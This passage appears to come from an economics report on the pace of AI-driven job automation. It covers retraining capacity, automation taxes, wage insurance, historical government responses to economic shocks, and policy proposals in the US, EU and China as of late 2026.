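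Levy Yeyati compares the thresholds with three illustrative gains. The smallest, 1.4 per cent, comes from survey data on working hours. The others, 4.1 and 9.4 per cent, come from OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 or 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. With capacity at 2.6 per cent, only the largest gain justifies the faster path, and only when free time counts.

All three thresholds are small for a technology that takes over 35 per cent of work. In the earlier weak-link example, making 35 per cent of tasks free would raise output by 54 per cent even if none of the displaced workers found another job, which would easily justify the faster path on this accounting. The thresholds therefore matter most if AI replaces many people but adds only moderately to output. If AI is transformative, the faster path is probably better for total output, and the dispute is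 about who gets the gains. This accounting gives a dollar gained by a shareholder the same weight as a dollar lost by a claims handler, so it can justify the faster path even though the gain in output would not make the displaced workers better off.

The thresholds also depend on capacity, in a way that is easy to misread.

| Capacity, share of workforce per year | Gain needed, counting free time | Gain needed, output only |
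|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

As capacity falls, acceleration at first adds more harm. But with a capacity of 1.31 per cent, 24 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force even on the slower path, compared with 45 per cent on the faster one. When capacity is lower still, so many leave on the slower path that acceleration adds less harm. The lower thresholds in the last two rows therefore mean that slowing down would keep fewer displaced workers in the labour force unless the country also built more capacity, not that the country is better prepared.

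### What one displacement costs other job seekers

When a firm displaces a worker, other people in the queue for jobs also wait longer. If 2.5 million people are already in the queue in the 100-million-worker country, one more person who joins it can expect to be placed at a rate of 0.73 a year, but total placements rise by only 0.38 a year. The remaining 0.35 are placements that other people in the queue would otherwise have had.

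Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower path costs other job seekers 1.29 years of average pay, on top of the 1.22 years that the worker's own transition costs. Displacing one more worker five years after the peak costs others only 0.46 years. Most of this fall comes from less congestion. He discounts both figures to the start of the transition, but that alone would reduce the cost only to about 1.06 years. With twice the capacity, the cost to others at the peak would be 0.31 years.

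The total cost of a displacement falls from 2.51 to 1.22 years of pay over those five years. If the job pays an average wage, automating it at the peak is worth doing only if AI saves at least 38 per cent of that wage each year. But a firm that bears none of the transition cost will automate for any saving. For example, if AI costs 70 per cent of a claims handler's pay, the insurer saves 30 per cent by automating at once, but waiting would be better overall. If AI costs 10 per cent of her pay, automating at once is better despite the queue. Automation therefore comes too early when it saves the firm relatively little.

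In the layoff trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, firms would earn more if they all automated less. Here, other job seekers bear the cost of the queue, so employers would have no shared reason to limit automation even if they could enforce an agreement.

Employers do sometimes pay for disruption they cause. Levy Yeyati's February 2026 version of the paper gives the example of Ford, which reorganised its Highland Park factory around the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370 per cent, and Ford responded by more than doubling wages. Ford needed those workers to stay, but an insurer has no comparable reason to compensate a handler it no longer needs.

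The February version also claimed that the best speed for society is lower than the speed the market would produce. The November version drops that claim and compares only particular speeds and dates. It supports the narrower conclusion that firms can automate some jobs too early, but it does not establish whether the market as a whole moves too fast.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even when retraining places are unlimited. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models displaced workers who take time to move to new occupations and cannot borrow enough against the higher pay they expect later.

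Suppose automation cuts a claims handler's income to $30,000, and she expects it to recover to $40,000 in five years. If an extra dollar is worth 1.78 times as much to her now as it will be then, she would be willing to borrow at up to 12 per cent a year. Her employer discounts future profits at perhaps 4 per cent, so it gives much less weight than she does to the early years of the transition, when lower pay hurts her most. She cannot get such a loan, but slower automation has a similar effect because it raises her income now and lowers output later.

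Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version of the model to American data, including the path of occupational wages since 1980. The best policy slows automation so that it gets halfway in 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent. In their 2022 working paper, they had estimated an overall gain of 4 per cent, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to how they build the model.

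Their estimate is also a poor guide to a transition that lasts only a few years. Half of the remaining automation takes about 8 years on Levy Yeyati's slower path and 2.4 years on the faster one, compared with 16 years in Beraja and Zorzi's model. Borrowing limits should do more harm when workers have less time to move or save. But the workers exposed to AI may have more to fall back on. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, finds that they are better educated and better paid than the workers exposed to Chinese imports. That is less reassuring for new graduates, who have had little time to save and seem to have been the first to feel AI's effects on hiring.

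### Why a tax differs from a delay

Taxing a technology can make the transition more gradual. So can slower technological progress, but it leaves the economy with worse technology for longer. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) supports a temporary tax, but its estimates do not support slowing technological progress.

Suppose a person does a task for $100 and AI can do it for $70. In their model, competition from AI pushes the worker's pay down to $70. A $10 tax on each use of AI raises its cost to $80, so her pay falls only to $80 and the government collects the $10. If AI instead improved more slowly and cost $80 without the tax, her pay would also be $80, but AI would use up the extra $10 in resources and nobody would receive it. The distinction applies to many ordinary obstacles. Incompatible software may protect a claims handler for a while, but the money her employer spends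 working around it produces nothing for anyone else.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to Americans who held routine jobs in 1985. By 2007, these workers' wages had fallen by 16 per cent relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. In the model, the best tax on automation would have been 7.5 to 10 per cent from 1985 to 1995, falling to as little as 1 per cent by 2020. It would have eliminated these workers' overall losses, equivalent to 1 to 3 per cent.

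In their estimates, workers left disrupted routine jobs at a rate of only 2.7 per cent a year, which would leave two thirds in the same occupation after 14.6 years. Levy Yeyati starts from a much faster transition of nine and a half months, a figure he takes from people already in a federal training programme. The two figures measure different things, since many routine workers kept their jobs at lower pay. If office workers leave their occupations as slowly, AI would reduce pay for most of them before they moved, even on the slower path.

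Trade offers further evidence on how fast a transition should be. Colombia began opening its economy in 1990 and cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent within two years. That pace would have been best only if workers had moved to other industries at about 20 per cent a year, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate that they moved at 3 per cent. For American workers exposed to Chinese imports, about 1.6 per cent of the workforce, they estimate losses equivalent to 9.5 to 12 per cent. Even the best temporary tariff would have left losses of just under 9 per cent. A gradual transition may therefore do little for a small group that a shock hits very hard.

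Slower trade would also have had costs for everyone else. *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (Pethokoukis, 2025) summarises an argument by the economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang that Chinese imports greatly benefited American consumers and mainly moved jobs between regions.

### What people lose while they wait

The thresholds above include only one kind of loss from delay, because Levy Yeyati treats AI's benefit as a one-off rise in output. If that rise is 9.4 per cent, postponing it by a year costs 9.4 per cent of one year's output and nothing afterwards. If AI instead raised the growth rate by one percentage point, a year's delay would leave output about 1 per cent lower in every later year. After ten years, the accumulated loss would be larger than in the one-off case, and it would keep rising.

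Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said in November that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. If he is right, the thresholds understate the case for speed. He also mentioned widespread job loss as a risk.

Some losses from delay do not show up in output, yet they can be as permanent as leaving the labour force. If AI helps researchers develop a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means that 20,000 people die who could have lived. Cheaper legal help likewise comes too late for people who have already lost their debt cases.

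A country can adopt AI faster for some uses than for others, a choice that a model with a single speed of transition cannot represent. For example, slowing the automation of claims handling at insurers need not delay researchers who use AI to look for medicines. A country loses least by postponing automation that would displace many people for a small saving.

Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs, worries that regulation will cause much of the delay. In Brown's account of the task force's November conference, he said that industries such as technology and media change fast, but that the law does not allow rapid change in health care, education and housing. These three industries account for some of American households' largest expenses. Andreessen expects regulation to limit both job losses and productivity gains, and warned that the economy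 might "continue to stagnate".

Andreessen is a major investor in AI (Rugaber 2026, *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*), so he has a financial interest in faster adoption. His basic point is still sound. A rule that keeps useful AI out of hospitals harms patients, even if it also protects jobs. How much it harms them depends on the rule, since some rules also protect patients from unsafe treatment. Regulation also does not block every gain, since hospitals use AI transcription.

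His argument also applies to the fields displaced workers might move into. Health care and education are obvious places for former office workers to look for jobs. If AI spread quickly there, patients and students might pay less, but people who had just retrained might find fewer openings. Cheaper services could instead attract so many customers that employers hired more staff. It is uncertain which effect would be larger.

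### If capacity grows or the new jobs disappear

Fixed capacity is the assumption most likely to make speed look too costly. If capacity grew by 5 per cent a year, the 7.2 per cent threshold would fall to 6.5 per cent. The improvement is small because the faster path peaks after only 2.2 years, when capacity would be 12 per cent higher, compared with 44 per cent higher at the peak of the slower path.

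AI could help capacity grow much faster. An AI tutor can teach thousands of people at once, and software could match them with employers. But a trainee nurse also needs supervised practice on a ward and a hospital with a vacancy. To keep pace with peak displacement on the faster path, capacity would have to rise from 2.6 to 8.75 per cent of the workforce a year. Better teaching could achieve that only if practical placements and job openings increased too.

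Levy Yeyati's model leaves out another way to adjust, retirement, and so understates the advantage of a slower transition. An employer can automate a retiring worker's job without displacing anyone, and if people work for forty years, about 2.5 per cent retire each year. In the 100-million-worker country, up to 13 million people would retire from the affected jobs during the 14.6 years of the slower path, but fewer than 4 million during the 4.4 years of the faster one. Retirements could therefore cover almost half of the 28 million automated jobs on the slower path and about a seventh on the faster one. Young people would still have to find other careers, but they could choose their training with that in mind.

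Adoption may also be less smooth than the S-shaped curve. If banks, insurers and call centres that together employed 5 per cent of the workforce all replaced their staff in the same year, they alone would displace almost twice as many people as the country could place in new jobs. The last tasks might take much longer to automate. *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models AI that learns from data produced by economic activity. In the cases where the model reaches full automation, progress can speed up and slow down early on, but the final stage is always slow. A transition could therefore overwhelm retraining for a few years even if full automation took decades.

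The assumption about new jobs matters most. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI never automates the work displaced people move into or makes it more productive. If AI made nurses and teachers more valuable, their pay could rise, and more people would wait for a place. Some growth models are even more optimistic about how easily workers can move. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, by default lets workers switch tasks without delay or cost, so it has no queue.

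If AI automated the new jobs too, retraining would be worth much less. In the main scenario, a new job is worth about 13.4 years of average pay. If it lasted only five years, it would be worth about 4.3 years of pay, and many more people would leave the queue. The gain needed to justify a fast transition could fall, because each person who left would give up less. Training more people would then achieve little, and displaced workers would need an income that did not depend on finding another job.

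## How quickly economic institutions have changed under pressure

People who lose work to AI may need income and training from programmes that mostly do not exist yet, so it matters how fast governments have built such programmes before. In March 2020, two weeks after the president declared an emergency, the US Congress voted to support the incomes of tens of millions of people. Britain paid its first national unemployment benefit in 1913, more than 140 years after its first water-powered cotton mill opened. The table separates passing a law from delivering help because the two have often been years apart.

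| Shock | First law in response | Working delivery | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: factory spinning, from 1771 | 1802, limits on apprentices' work | 1833, factory inspectors; 1913, unemployment benefit | Late 1830s, fewer young children in mills |
| United States: crash of October 1929 | July 1932, federal loans for relief | 1933–34, relief and public jobs; 1936–39, unemployment benefit | 1930s, fewer infant deaths in cities with more relief |
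| United States: China joins the World Trade Organization, December 2001 | 2002, expansion of a 1962 programme | 2009–10, wider coverage and a peak in approvals | Higher earnings for the minority who got help |
| United States: pandemic, March 2020 | March 2020, paid leave and income support | April to June 2020 | 2020, lower poverty |

These four cases are useful mainly for showing what delayed governments. They are too few to establish how quickly reform happens in general, and three of them come from one country.

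### Britain during industrialisation

In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Gregory Clark, using different price data, estimated faster wage growth in the early period, so historians still dispute how severe the wage stagnation was.

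Allen argues that new machines raised the demand for capital, profits paid for it, and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated. Wang Song, an economist at China's Central Party School, instead blames the relations between owners and workers, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. If Allen is right, earlier labour laws would have made factory work less brutal but might not have ended the pause in wage growth much sooner.

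Parliament first limited factory work in 1802, but only for apprentices, and it left enforcement to unpaid local visitors. Serious enforcement began 31 years later, when a new law created four inspectors. The 1833 law also banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of those under thirteen. The number of young children in the mills fell sharply within five years, although new machines that needed fewer children also contributed.

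Help with lost income came much later. The government began paying old-age pensions in January 1909, and within four years few people over 70 still relied on poor relief outside the workhouse. The National Insurance Act followed in 1911, and unemployment benefit began in January 1913 for about 2.25 million workers in trades such as shipbuilding and engineering.

Parliament could act faster when its members agreed. A royal commission began examining poor relief in 1832, and by 1834 a new law had made relief harsher for people able to work. At the time, about 200,000 handloom weavers were losing their living to power looms, and most working men could not vote. Rapid institutional change can therefore leave displaced workers worse off.

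### The United States after 1929

When the stock market crashed in October 1929, the United States had no national system to support unemployed people, who relied on charities and local governments. Congress first lent the states money for relief in July 1932, almost three years later. Unemployment reached about 25 per cent in 1933.

The response sped up after Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933. Congress approved relief grants to the states in May. In November Roosevelt created the Civil Works Administration, which employed about 4 million people by mid-January 1934 and closed that spring. The economists Price Fishback, Michael Haines and Shawn Kantor later compared American cities and found that more relief spending led to fewer infant deaths.

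Permanent unemployment insurance took longer. Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935, but each state had to pass its own law and set up offices to record wages and pay claims. Wisconsin, which had passed its law in 1932, paid the first benefits in August 1936. The last states began paying in 1939, four years after the federal law and ten years after the crash. The original act left out farm and domestic workers.

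### A programme that existed before the shock

*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created the programme in 1962, almost forty years before China joined the World Trade Organization, because it wanted to cut tariffs without leaving displaced workers to bear the whole cost. Together with unemployment insurance, the programme could pay up to 75 per cent of a worker's former wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks during training.

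Applicants had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. The tariff commission interpreted this so strictly that it approved none of the first 26 applications and granted its first approvals only in November 1969. In 1974 Congress loosened the test and required a decision within 60 days. Between 1975 and 1981, 1.3 million workers qualified. Then Congress cut the allowances and the Reagan administration took a harder line. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982.

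Congress expanded the programme again in 2002, but service workers could not apply until 2009. Approvals reached about 280,000 in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980. By then, much of the damage had happened. American manufacturers shed about 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2016 (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*), though imports caused only part of that loss. Hyman cites evidence that workers hit by Chinese imports turned to disability insurance rather than to the programme meant for them.

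Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people it had approved before then. Leibenluft mainly criticises it for failing to reach many of the workers it was designed to help. Passing the law before the shock was not enough, because eligibility was too narrow and support for the programme depended on each round of trade politics.

### Pandemic income support

Congress passed its main relief law, the CARES Act, on 27 March 2020, after a 96–0 vote in the Senate. The law sent most adults up to $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefit and created a temporary benefit for self-employed people.

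How soon people got the money depended on what records the government already had. The tax agency had many people's bank details and paid tens of millions of them by mid-April. Others waited weeks for a cheque or a prepaid card. States had to build new systems to pay the benefit for self-employed people, and some states did not start paying until late May or later.

Congress chose a flat $600 because many state computer systems could not easily pay each worker a set share of former wages. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that, as a result, most eligible workers could get more from benefits than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud accounted for between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits. Even so, the Census Bureau's broader poverty measure, which counts government aid, fell from about 11.8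 per cent in 2019 to 9.1 per cent in 2020.

Britain's furlough scheme, which paid 80 per cent of the wages of staff with no work to do, also relied on existing records. Employers already sent the tax authority payroll data every time they paid their staff. The government announced the scheme on 20 March and opened it to employers on 20 April. At first it left out people who had changed jobs too recently to appear in the payroll data from their new employers.

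### Whether gradual job loss would bring a fast response

In each of the fast responses, the crisis was obvious, politicians broadly agreed that people needed money, and governments could borrow it. In 2020 governments could also use existing payment systems. The Civil Works Administration had no such system in 1933, but it drew on staff and projects from the relief programmes that had begun that spring. Voters in 2020 also expected the emergency to end, which made it easier to agree on generous help.

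Gradual job loss would be harder to see. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Employment statistics do not change because the workers still have jobs, but their hours or pay may fall. The paper is about AI in robots and other machines, but the same could happen at an insurer where AI takes over simple claims.

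Unemployment could also remain too low to trigger extra help. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill under which benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. In a country with 100 million workers and 4.3 per cent unemployment, having 2.5 million displaced people waiting for retraining and new jobs would raise unemployment to at most 6.8 per cent, so the extension would not start. Yet in Levy Yeyati's model of retraining queues, their average wait would be 16 months. With 5 million people waiting, unemployment could pass the trigger, but the average wait would be 25 months, about twice as long as the extended benefit.

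Unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent work, so graduates who can't find a first job cannot claim it. This gap is serious because the American and Danish studies of AI's early effects found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more.

When no suitable programme exists, people use whichever one they can. Displaced manufacturing workers, for example, went onto disability insurance. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) gives a similar example from the internet. American platforms removed fake images when people reported them as copyright violations but not as privacy violations, because only copyright law required removal. The first institutional response to AI job loss may likewise come from programmes designed for other purposes.

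Borrowing should be a smaller obstacle at first. If the country with 100 million workers paid 5 million displaced people half the average wage, the cost would be about 1.5 per cent of national output a year, assuming wages make up 60 per cent of output. By comparison, the CARES Act cost more than $2 trillion, about a tenth of American output. But AI could displace people permanently, and paying 28 million of them at the same rate would cost 8.4 per cent of output a year. A government could not borrow that much indefinitely, so it would have to agree on who should pay more tax.

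### Whether retraining and wage insurance work

Even if a government acted in time, its programmes would still need to help the people who enter them. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers in a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The Labor Department assigned applications to investigators, some of whom approved more than others. Similar groups of workers therefore had different chances of getting help, which let Hyman separate the programme's effect from differences between applicants.

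Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages. In areas with high unemployment, retrained workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

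By the tenth year, however, participants were earning no more per year than the others, perhaps because their new skills had become obsolete. The training and extended benefits cost about $25,000 a year for two years, roughly as much as the gain in earnings. Hyman estimates the programme's annual return at 0 to 9.1 per cent. If AI changes the skills employers want faster than earlier technologies did, the gains from retraining could fade sooner.

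An official evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues in 2012 was more negative. It compared participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment insurance, and found little effect on whether they were working or studying. The participants had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished training during the recession that began in 2007. The evaluation also followed them for only four years. Hyman's design better rules out hidden differences between the groups, but his result mainly applies to borderline applications, where the choice of investigator mattered.

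Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. The American programme covered up to half the difference for up to two years, so a claims handler who went from earning $48,000 to $40,000 could get $4,000 a year. Only people aged 50 or over were eligible, so *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, in a sample of 76,500 people. To remove the effect of other programmes that also change at 50, it makes the same comparison among workers whose firms' applications had failed.

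Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference had disappeared after four. They earned over $18,000 more across the four years, not counting the subsidy, which was about 26 per cent above the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. The gain came mostly from finding work sooner. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the extra taxes and lower unemployment payments more than covered the cost of the programme.

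Other countries had weaker results. Canada tested a 75 per cent subsidy, but people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few used it. In Germany people had to apply before they started the new job, and take-up was also low. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, found that wage insurance and retraining might have similar long-run effects.

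Wage insurance needs no instructors or training places, so a government could expand it quickly. But the American estimate comes from a small programme. If millions of people searched for work at once, a subsidy that helped one person find a job sooner might leave someone else without that job. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger programme could have such effects. Wage insurance also gives nothing to people who don't find a new job.

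### What governments had done by December 2026

By the end of 2026, the United States, the European Union and China had all responded to AI's possible effects on work, but most of the new measures were bills, guidance or drafts.

| | In force | Bills, guidance and drafts | Lapsed or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State unemployment insurance; notice of mass layoffs | Longer benefits; a tax on AI tokens; a trust fund for workers | Trade Adjustment Assistance, lapsed in 2022 |
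| European Union | Ban on inferring workers' emotions; platform work directive; fund for large redundancies | Quality Jobs Act | Stricter rules for AI in hiring and management, now due in December 2027 |
| China | Unemployment insurance; general labour law | Guidelines on AI and employment | |

The United States has no federal programme specifically for people displaced by AI. Most states pay ordinary unemployment benefit for up to 26 weeks, and a 1988 law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Brookings describes some emerging state policies, including a "right to retraining", but says that no level of government appears to have a plan.

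Members of Congress introduced several bills in the second half of 2026, many of them to create training programmes (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). Three House Democrats proposed the first bill in the table on 7 August (Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The trust fund comes from a September bill (Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

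Senator Ron Wyden introduced the bill for longer unemployment benefits on 23 October. The co-sponsors Blake lists are all Democrats, so it lacked the cross-party agreement of March 2020. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Collecting information has more cross-party agreement. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator want better data on AI and work.

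European law on AI and work mostly governs how employers may use AI on people who have jobs. The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the Platform Work Directive presumes that people who work through apps are employees unless the company shows otherwise, and requires companies to explain how they use algorithms to manage people. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

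The EU has also delayed some protections. The AI Act's stricter rules for systems that help to hire, promote or dismiss people were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. In May 2026 they took machinery with AI safety components out of the act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into separate machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) say this leaves workers in a two-year limbo.

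The European Commission plans to propose a Quality Jobs Act on 15 December. Leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI to assess workers' mental abilities from brain data, and would require national governments to keep management by algorithm proportionate, according to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text could still change, and it would need approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

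National unemployment insurance, rather than any of these European rules, provides income to people who lose their jobs. Since 2021 an EU fund has also been able to help workers displaced by automation, but it normally requires at least 200 redundancies, so it suits the closure of a large call centre better than job losses spread over hundreds of small firms.

China has come closest to an official policy on the pace of automation. A vice minister announced an employment initiative on 10 October (Xinhua, *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances*, 2026), and the central government published guidelines on 23 October. The guidelines contain 18 tasks in six areas, including training, social security and a mechanism for assessing the risks AI poses to jobs (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026).

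Yicai Global reports that the guidelines call for using AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, and for carefully managing its pace in labour-intensive industries. They encourage companies to warn affected staff before deploying AI on a large scale. The guidelines are not a statute, and whether they slow automation will depend on what ministries and local officials require of firms. Local officials may also want to attract AI investment.

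Liu counts a government as having responded only once it has changed an enforceable duty, opened a formal review, activated a funded programme or delivered help. Statements and early consultations do not count. By that test, the American bills and the leaked European drafts are not yet responses, and the Chinese guidelines will not be until officials fund or enforce them.

### The IMF's work on readiness

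The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to assess how ready countries are for AI with its AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies and combines measures of digital infrastructure, skills, labour policies, innovation and regulation, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF releases AI preparedness index for 174 countries* (2024). The IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026) presents a newer index of skills for 23 countries.

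Workers in a country that scores well on the broader index could still be displaced faster than public programmes could help them, because good digital infrastructure and skilled staff also help firms adopt AI. A more direct test would be how many weeks a government needs to pay a new benefit to people who are not already in its records.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises an IMF workshop that addressed this question more directly. About 50 IMF staff and outside experts considered two five-year scenarios. In both, AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. AI spread rapidly in one scenario, but regulation, public resistance and a lack of skills slowed its spread in the other.

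Participants thought existing unemployment insurance and retraining would probably be insufficient if AI spread rapidly. They expected disruption even in the slower scenario. Licences, unions and political influence would protect many older workers, while younger people would be more likely to lose out. Governments would also have to spend more just as lower wages and employment reduced tax revenue. If investors expected rapid growth, interest rates could rise before the growth arrived and make public debt more expensive. The borrowing capacity that helped in 2020 could therefore shrink when governments needed it.

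Barhoumi and colleagues call state capacity, meaning a government's ability to collect taxes, deliver support and gather data, a "binding constraint" on a good outcome. This is a judgement from an expert workshop, not a measurement. Korinek helped organise the workshop, so it is not independent support for his view that institutions will be too slow. But Trade Adjustment Assistance and the late pandemic payments show how weak administration can keep help from people who are legally entitled to it.

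### Waiting for the effects or preparing for them

The best argument for waiting is that governments can design better help once they know who needs it. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance decades before the China shock, but left out service workers and set an eligibility test that almost nobody could pass. In 2020, by contrast, Congress waited until the harm was obvious, then acted within weeks. Yicai Global quotes Wei Qijia, a researcher at a Chinese government information centre, who warns against exaggerating AI's effect on jobs but also wants stronger protection for workers.

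Others think waiting is too risky. The Chinese economist Cai Fang argues that governments should prepare before people feel the effects, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty is no excuse for not passing laws now. At a discussion hosted by the Hoover Institution (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, recommended planning how policy should respond if unemployment rose or workers' share of income fell quickly.

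The pandemic response is weaker evidence for waiting to prepare for AI than it seems. Governments decided quickly how much to pay, but the fastest payments went through systems that had taken decades to build, and people outside those systems waited longer. Officials also knew within days that millions of people had lost their jobs, whereas even basic facts about AI's effects on work are missing. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, point out that AI companies hold the most reliable data on how AI is used, and want the EU to require them to give researchers access.

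Delays in gathering evidence and building programmes can add up. In 2026, economists published their estimates for Danish firms that had adopted AI about three years earlier, in 2023. American states took four years after the Social Security Act to get unemployment insurance working everywhere. A government that waited three years for similar evidence and then took four years to build a new programme would deliver help after seven years. On the slower of Levy Yeyati's two paths, displacement peaks 7.3 years after AI reaches a tenth of its eventual use. If the government started waiting for evidence when AI reached that tenth, help would arrive just before the peak. On the faster path, AI would reach 90 per cent of its eventual use more than two years before help arrived.

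Governments can shorten this delay without knowing which jobs AI will take. They could start recording the earnings of self-employed people, modernise the computers that pay benefits and collect better data on hiring. A legislature cannot put these in place in a few weeks, but it can still decide how much to pay, and to whom, once the losses are visible.

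## Which measures could buy time and who must agree to them

A government can respond to rapid automation by slowing it, by helping more displaced workers into new jobs each year, or by paying people who have lost their income. A legislature can raise unemployment benefit on its own, but slowing automation may require cooperation from other countries, because some of the work can move abroad.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Who must agree |
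|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Speed of automation | A legislature, and perhaps the countries where the work could go |
| Payments from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams | Speed of automation | A legislature or regulator |
| More training places, easier licensing | Adjustment capacity | Governments, colleges, licensing boards and employers |
| Wage insurance | Incomes, and how soon people take new jobs | A legislature |
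| Unemployment benefit, basic income, public wealth fund | Incomes | A legislature |

Adding adjustment capacity can reduce the cost of displacement as much as a long delay. In Levy Yeyati's model of retraining queues, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition costs 2.51 years of average pay. Displacing that worker five years later would cost 1.22 years of pay, while doubling capacity would lower the cost at the peak to 1.07. Halving capacity would raise it to 4.52. The calculation leaves out the cost of the extra training places.

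### Six remedies for the layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies on a model in which each firm's layoffs reduce sales across the industry, but the firm ignores most of that loss. In the five-firm example, each firm automates 63 per cent of its tasks, although automating 35 per cent would maximise their joint profits.

A universal basic income does not change the 63 per cent. Everyone receives the same payment with or without a job, so customers spend more, but each layoff still removes the same amount of spending. A tax on profits doesn't change it either. If the government takes a quarter of a firm's profits, the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it.

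Retraining reduces the excess automation but eliminates it only if displaced workers recover all their lost wages. Giving workers a share of profits helps only a little. Even if workers received all the profits, each firm would still automate 58 per cent of its tasks. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because each dollar it gave its workers would add only 10 cents to its own sales.

The fifth remedy is bargaining. Workers can negotiate severance pay with their own employer, but rival firms bear most of the lost sales. Those firms could try to agree on restraint, but each would earn more by breaking the agreement.

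The last remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that automating it costs other firms:

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.35 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.28.

The firm already bears the other 0.07 of the industry's loss. Subtracting the tax and its own lost sales from its saving of 0.7 leaves 0.35, so the firm stops at 35 per cent.

### Who gains from the tax

Whether firms would support the tax depends on who gets the money. Profit in the table is again the gain over no automation, in wages per 100 tasks.

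| | Tasks automated | Profit gained | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 63% | 2.2 | 56% |
| Tax of 0.28, returned to firms in equal shares | 35% | 6.1 | 76% |
| Tax of 0.20, paid to displaced workers | 45% | 1.1 | 78% |

The tax is lower in the last row because displaced workers spend part of what they receive, so each layoff costs the industry less. Workers do slightly better than in the second row, but firms earn only half as much as they would with no tax. If the government took 0.28 per task and spent the money elsewhere, firms would be 3.7 worse off than if nobody had automated. Firms might therefore accept a tax that returned the money to them but oppose one that compensated the people they laid off.

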